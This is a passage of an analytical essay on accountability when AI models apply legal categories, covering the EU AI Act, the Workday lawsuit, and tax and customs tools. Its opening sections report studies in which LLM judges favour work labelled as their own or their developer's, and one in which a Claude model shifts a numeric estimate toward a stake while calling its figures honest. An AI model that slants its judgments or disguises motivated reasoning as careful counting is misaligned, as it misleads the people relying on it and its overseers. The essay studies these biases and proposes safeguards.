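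A later experiment, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), separated how a model rates its own work from the effect of a label. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times. The models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Before any adjustment, GPT-5.5 gave its own selections an average of 5.78 and the others 4.92. However, nearly every judge rated some models' selections higher than the rest, and some judges were stricter than others. Once the researchers accounted for both and set aside two judges that barely distinguished between selections, the models on average showed no preference for their own.

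The researchers presented each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The label "your own" raised the average rating by about 0.4 points, regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten models gave higher ratings under it. Removing the label would therefore be a simple precaution whenever a model checks another model's draft classification.

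Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, come closest to asking whether a model favours its developer. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. In another, the user asked whether language models would lead to human-level AI and included a tweet that criticized language models and tagged a company. Claude models again favoured Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI on either question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

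The result for the GPT models did not hold in every test. The researchers also had coding agents grade answers in a spreadsheet that attributed each answer to a named model, although a single model had written them all. Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. Codex, OpenAI's agent, favoured the answers labelled as GPT-4o's on one of two sets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

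Betley and colleagues warn against ranking developers by these results. They designed most of the tests by trying them on Claude models first, which is likely to make Claude look worse, and many of the biases were small. A model that isn't biased toward its developer might still favour something else in its answers.

Another of their tests matters for legal categories because it involves a threshold. A user asked how many spots all living giraffes have, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a given number. In one example, the estimate had to be below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times and settled on 36 million, describing its figures as honest along the way. A model estimating how many meals Ruth shares with Carl could similarly revise its estimate past one half, in whichever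 direction its training favored, and its written reasoning might look like careful counting.

No study appears to have tested whether models apply a law more leniently to their own developers. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a developer whose model crosses the Act's computing threshold may argue that these duties should not apply to it. If that developer asks its own model to assess the argument, nobody knows how far to discount the answer.

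To test whether a model favours its maker, researchers could take descriptions of AI systems, change only the provider's name, and have models from several developers classify each version. Suppose Claude gives compliance scores that are 0.3 points higher when the provider is Anthropic than when it is OpenAI. If the GPT and Gemini models show a gap of 0.2 points in the same direction, most of Claude's gap probably reflects Anthropic's reputation in the training data, and only the remaining 0.1 points or so would suggest that Claude favours its maker.

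### Safeguards against self-interest

The main proposals work against different parts of the problem:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator writes the prompt and runs the model | The company cannot choose the question or the model | The company still describes its own product |
| Models from several developers classify each case | One developer's bias cannot decide the result | All the models may read the same slanted description |
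| The company logs every query | It cannot quietly discard unfavorable answers | It can practice on another account |
| Officials audit a random sample | A wrong result can come to light whatever caused it | Most cases escape, and the auditor needs a reliable answer |

If a regulator that holds the prompt publishes it, companies can test descriptions until one gets the classification they want. If the regulator keeps it secret, nobody can object that it misstates the law. Publishing is the better choice, because the legal reading should be open to challenge and the regulator can limit this testing in other ways. It could replace the free description with specific questions, such as whether the system produces a score for each person, and hold companies responsible for false answers. The regulator also needs to have no stake in the result, since Ruth would gain little if the prompt were held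 by the agency that saves money when she loses.

Using several models helps only if the company cannot choose among their answers. Suppose three independent models each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly returning "not high-risk". The company has a 49 percent chance of getting a wrong exemption if one favourable answer is enough, but only a 0.8 percent chance if all three must agree. However, if each model correctly identifies an exempt system 80 percent of the time, all three will do so for only 51 percent of exempt systems, and officials will have to examine the rest. The extra work may still be worthwhile where a wrong exemption could hurt many people.

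Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. A log of ten prompts in which the word "ranks" disappears after the third refusal would be good evidence that a provider meant to avoid the rules, and the AI Act's fine for misclassification depends on that intent. A provider planning this would use a private account, so a missing log proves little. A regulator could reduce the problem by accepting a model's answer as support only if it came from a logged service, and by requiring the provider to submit its description before the first query.

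Random audits depend less on the company's cooperation, but the authority needs a list of systems to sample. Without the registration duty that the Commission wanted to drop, it would have no list of the systems whose providers had declared them exempt, which is the best argument for keeping the duty.

The penalty must also be large enough to deter false claims. For most breaches of a provider's duties, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the lower figure is the limit. A small company with a turnover of €8 million could face at most €240,000. If authorities audited 5 percent of exempt systems each year and caught every false claim, the company's expected fine for a false claim would be €12,000 a year, which may be much less than the cost of complying. An order to comply would end the saving, but only for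 audited companies.

Changing who pays the classifier may reduce bias more than checking its answers does. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a change of this kind in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Their *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change had the largest effect, and its results may not apply to language models because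 the auditors were people.

CMS could try something similar in WISeR without changing the companies' software. It could pay the companies a flat fee per review, whether they approve or refuse, and have outside clinicians recheck a random sample of approvals and refusals. Comparing refusal rates before and after the change would also show how much the current payments affect decisions.

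## Which party answers when several shaped the result

Changing how a classifier is paid may reduce its bias, but it does not settle who must correct a wrong answer. Several parties could have contributed to Ruth's denial. Congress used the word "customarily" without defining it. The state agency chose a reading, a software vendor turned that reading into a prompt, a developer trained the model that received the prompt, and Ruth filled in the form. Under the instrument argument, the agency answers to Ruth for all of this. The argument does not settle what the others owe the agency, whether any of them owes Ruth anything directly, or who could prove which of them caused the mistake.

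| Party | What it controls | Evidence it holds | Its legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | The words of the household definition | Drafts and committee reports | None to an applicant who finds the words vague |
| State agency | The reading of the rule, the choice of system, the time for review | The case file, staff guidance, records of reversals | Decide lawfully, give reasons and a hearing, restore benefits |
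| Vendor | The prompt, the settings, the date of a model update | Prompts, test results, version history | In the US, mainly what its contract promises; in the EU, a provider's duties if the system is high-risk |
| Model developer | Training and new versions | Training data and internal tests | In the EU, documentation for companies that build on the model; in the US, little that Ruth could enforce |
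| Ruth | Her account of how she eats | Receipts, her own memory, Carl's word | Answer truthfully and cooperate |

The agency owes Ruth the most, but the vendor and the developer hold most of the evidence about why the software went wrong. An agency that wants that evidence has to negotiate access to it before signing the contract.

### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops or markets a system, and the deployer, who uses it. Under *Article 16* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, and show through a conformity assessment before launch that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system later turns out not to comply, the provider must correct it.

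Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to believe the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. Article 86, in the text published by the European Commission, requires the deployer alone to explain a decision, although the provider usually knows more about how the system works.

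If Ruth's agency were in the EU and had bought its system, it would be fairly clear who was responsible for what. The vendor would answer to regulators if it had never tested the system on roommates, and the agency would answer if it fed in scans with pages missing. Once the postponed high-risk duties apply, Ruth could complain to a national authority about either failure, but she could not claim compensation under the Act.

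### How a deployer becomes a provider

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways a deployer can take on the provider's duties. The deployer can put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently. It can substantially modify a high-risk system, which roughly means making a change that the conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. It can also change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

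The last of these matters most for language models. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't altered the model. If it instead gives the chatbot to all its employees, and some personnel staff use it to summarize and compare CVs, Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company becomes such a provider.

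A benefits agency could face the same uncertainty. It would be the provider if it built an eligibility tool on a licensed chatbot, but it might not be if its caseworkers pasted files into the chatbot on their own initiative. If it were not, it would have fewer legal duties in the second case despite being more careless, since nobody would have tested what the caseworkers were doing.

Ordinary maintenance can also make it unclear who is accountable. A personnel department may lower the score an applicant needs, using settings the vendor supplied, or the vendor may replace the underlying model with a newer one. Whether such a change is substantial depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated it. Schnurr points out that a provider can therefore influence who must reassess the system by choosing how broadly to write that assessment. He also describes a hospital where an update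 to one vendor's risk score makes another vendor's ward alarm less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm. Ruth could face a similar problem if one model extracted facts from her form and a separate program applied the threshold.

Once a deployer has become the provider, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider, and the amendments in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specify that it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. But it has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could put that restriction in its standard terms, and an agency that overlooked it would have all of a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfill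 them. The Act separately requires a high-risk provider and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on information and access, so the agency should get that agreement signed before it builds anything.

Training a licensed model further on an agency's old decisions leaves a smaller gap in accountability. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A benefits agency would use far less. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the guidelines nor the Act names a party to ensure that smaller modifications comply with the rules for general-purpose models.

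### Suing the vendor

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so people harmed by a vendor's software must rely on older laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform of the software company Workday and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, not the employers. The dispute over who must answer for the software is much the same as it would be for a language model that applies legal categories, although the court has described Workday's screening tools as using machine learning, not as language models, and choosing whom to interview is not a legal classification.

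Federal employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have handed it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, did take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

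Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers without telling them. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would then be liable unless the vendor was. Under Lin's reading, the vendor can be liable, and this doesn't remove any liability the employers have.

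Lin was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday intended the result. The remaining theory is disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that this group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features, not those whom an employer screened out by its own criteria. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, which makes an agent directly liable for its own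 conduct whether or not its customer is liable.

Proving any of this has been difficult because the evidence is spread across several parties. According to Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could withhold its bias tests, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' data on applicants, because it did not control that data. The plaintiffs had demanded data from third parties too, some of whom told them to get it from Workday. Strydom reports that the court added in July that Workday did not possess the customers' data either, because it is stored in password-protected customer accounts that Workday may not freely open.

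On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to block the case from proceeding as a class action and to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them. It also argues that the applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people join such a lawsuit after employers reject them, so they would report rejections from both sets of employers even if the features made rejection more likely. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and no court has found that the tools discriminate.

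Ruth probably could not bring a similar claim about her benefits. Mobley's federal claims depend on statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, while the household rule is addressed to state agencies.

### Canada's responsible official

Canada's federal government has tried to settle responsibility in advance by naming an official. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a program responsible for any system that makes or supports the program's administrative decisions, unless the department's head names someone else. The directive therefore also covers systems that only draft recommendations.

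Before launch, this official must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels according to its effects, from minor and easy to reverse to severe and permanent. She must also have the data tested for bias, consult the department's lawyers and plan how to monitor the results. People must be told that the system is in use and, after a decision, be given an explanation of it and of how to challenge it. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

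The directive also requires a department that licenses proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it, in order to respond to an audit or a lawsuit. Houston's school district had no such right when it used SAS's secret scores to judge its teachers.

The directive is an internal policy, not a statute, and does not bind provinces or companies. An official who ignores it faces consequences from her employer. A person whose claim she refused has to go to court under ordinary administrative law, where the breach may help the claimant's case. The department also fills in its own questionnaire, and because a higher level means hiring people to make the decisions, it has a reason to describe the effects as easy to reverse.

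### When the government's own answer was wrong

Sometimes the person harmed by a wrong classification is the one who requested it. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined tools such as the Interactive Tax Assistant of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). This tool, which is not a language model, asks a taxpayer a fixed series of questions and then tells her, for example, whether she can deduct an expense.

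Blank and Osofsky use the word "simplexity" for explanations that make complicated law look simple without changing it. A printed leaflet can do this too, but an online tool gives a personal answer at once and usually leaves out the qualifications, so people have more reason to trust it. A taxpayer who is wrongly told that she cannot claim a deduction will probably never find out about the error, while one who wrongly claims it may hear from the IRS.

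If a tool wrongly approves a $5,000 deduction for someone who pays tax at 22 percent, she underpays by $1,100 and still owes that amount with interest. If the IRS considers her negligent, it can add a penalty of 20 percent, or $220. At most, she can cite her reliance on the tool to contest that penalty. Congress has told the IRS to cancel penalties that result from its own mistaken written advice, but only if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and supplied accurate facts, so clicking through an online questionnaire is unlikely to qualify.

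The Supreme Court's decision in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) helps explain why the tax itself stays due. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, asked a Navy office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him an outdated rule, he worked extra hours as a school bus driver, and he lost six months of payments worth $3,993. The Court held that he could not recover them, because the Constitution lets the Treasury pay out only what Congress has authorized. Otherwise, any government employee could in effect spend public money by making a mistake. The justices also feared that agencies would stop giving advice if they were bound by every statement they made.

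That fear seems more reasonable for a telephone call than for a published tool, because an agency can test one program before millions of taxpayers use it but cannot check what thousands of employees tell people. In 2022, after a study by Blank and Osofsky, ACUS recommended that agencies consider whether to protect people from penalties if they relied on such a tool in good faith. An airline, by contrast, had to compensate a customer its chatbot misled.

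In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI service, to answer questions from business owners. Colin Lecher tested it for *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*, which The Markup published in March 2024. The chatbot wrote that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. Officials kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings that its answers might be wrong and were not legal advice. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down to save money.

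A landlord who followed the chatbot's advice would have been liable to the tenant he turned away. He would probably have had no claim against anyone, even though he had asked the city what its own law required. New York courts very rarely hold a public body to its employees' mistaken statements, and the warnings would have further weakened his case against the city.

### Importers and reasonable care

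US customs law makes it hard for an importer to blame software for a misclassification. A statute amended in 1993 requires the importer to use "reasonable care" in classifying goods, no matter who or what suggested the tariff code. Suppose a firm imports $200,000 worth of shoes, and its software picks a code with a 10 percent duty when the correct code carries 20 percent. The firm owes another $20,000 even if it was careful. If it was negligent, the government can add a penalty of up to twice the lost duty, or $40,000.

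Under the statute, the government also does not have to find out how the software failed. Once the government proves that the tariff code was wrong, the importer has to prove that it was not negligent. The burden therefore falls on the party that chose the tool and kept the records, whereas Mobley has to build his case from other people's files.

An importer can show care by giving a customs broker or lawyer the full facts and following the advice. A code from a model is weaker evidence of care, because the best system on one benchmark got fewer than half of the full codes right. The importer could still use a model to narrow the choices and then check the tariff's notes and past rulings.

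An importer can also describe a product to US Customs and Border Protection before shipping it and ask for a free ruling. The agency must follow that ruling if the description was accurate. Taxpayers can request something similar from the IRS, but the fee runs to thousands of dollars, which isn't worth paying when $1,100 is at stake.

### One wrong denial

Suppose Ruth writes on her form that she and Carl share a refrigerator and leaves the line about meals blank. The vendor has prompted the model to note "any sign of shared food". In January the vendor switches to a new version of the model, which treats the refrigerator as one. A caseworker approves the draft in 90 seconds, and Ruth loses $306 a month.

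If she wins a hearing three months later, the agency owes her $918 and cannot send her to the vendor or the developer for it. The agency also cannot use her blank answer as a defense, because the blank gave the caseworker a reason to ask about meals rather than assume the answer.

The agency may then want its money back from whoever caused the mistake. If the vendor kept the old prompt and the developer still offers the old model, the agency can have Ruth's file run 20 times in each combination and count how often the result is "one household":

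| | Vendor's prompt | Prompt that requires evidence about meals |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| New model | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

These results indicate that the prompt and the new model caused the error together. The vendor wrote the prompt and chose when to switch models, so it was best placed to prevent that combination. Whether it has to pay depends on its contract with the agency. If the agency required a new test after every update, it has a good claim against the vendor. If the agency accepted the vendor's standard terms, it may have agreed to a low limit on the vendor's liability or to no liability at all. The developer probably made no promise to the vendor or the agency about how its model would handle refrigerators.

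The agency also has to answer for giving its caseworker 90 seconds, and it can't shift responsibility for that failure to anyone else. Nobody answers for the vagueness of "customarily", although a court can overrule the agency's reading of the word.

Ruth may have other losses, such as a $75 fee for paying her rent late. The duty to restore benefits doesn't cover these, and states are generally immune from claims for damages unless they have consented to them. She has no contract with the vendor or the developer, and without one, American courts usually don't let people recover purely financial losses from a careless supplier. She would have much the same trouble in the EU. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 8, 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not a refused benefit.

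Delay can also reduce what the agency owes, because federal regulations generally limit restored SNAP benefits to the 12 months before the person asks for them or the agency discovers the error. If Ruth believes the letter and learns only two years later that sharing a refrigerator proved nothing, she will have gone without $7,344 in benefits. The agency must restore no more than $3,672 of that, and she can't claim the rest from anyone else.
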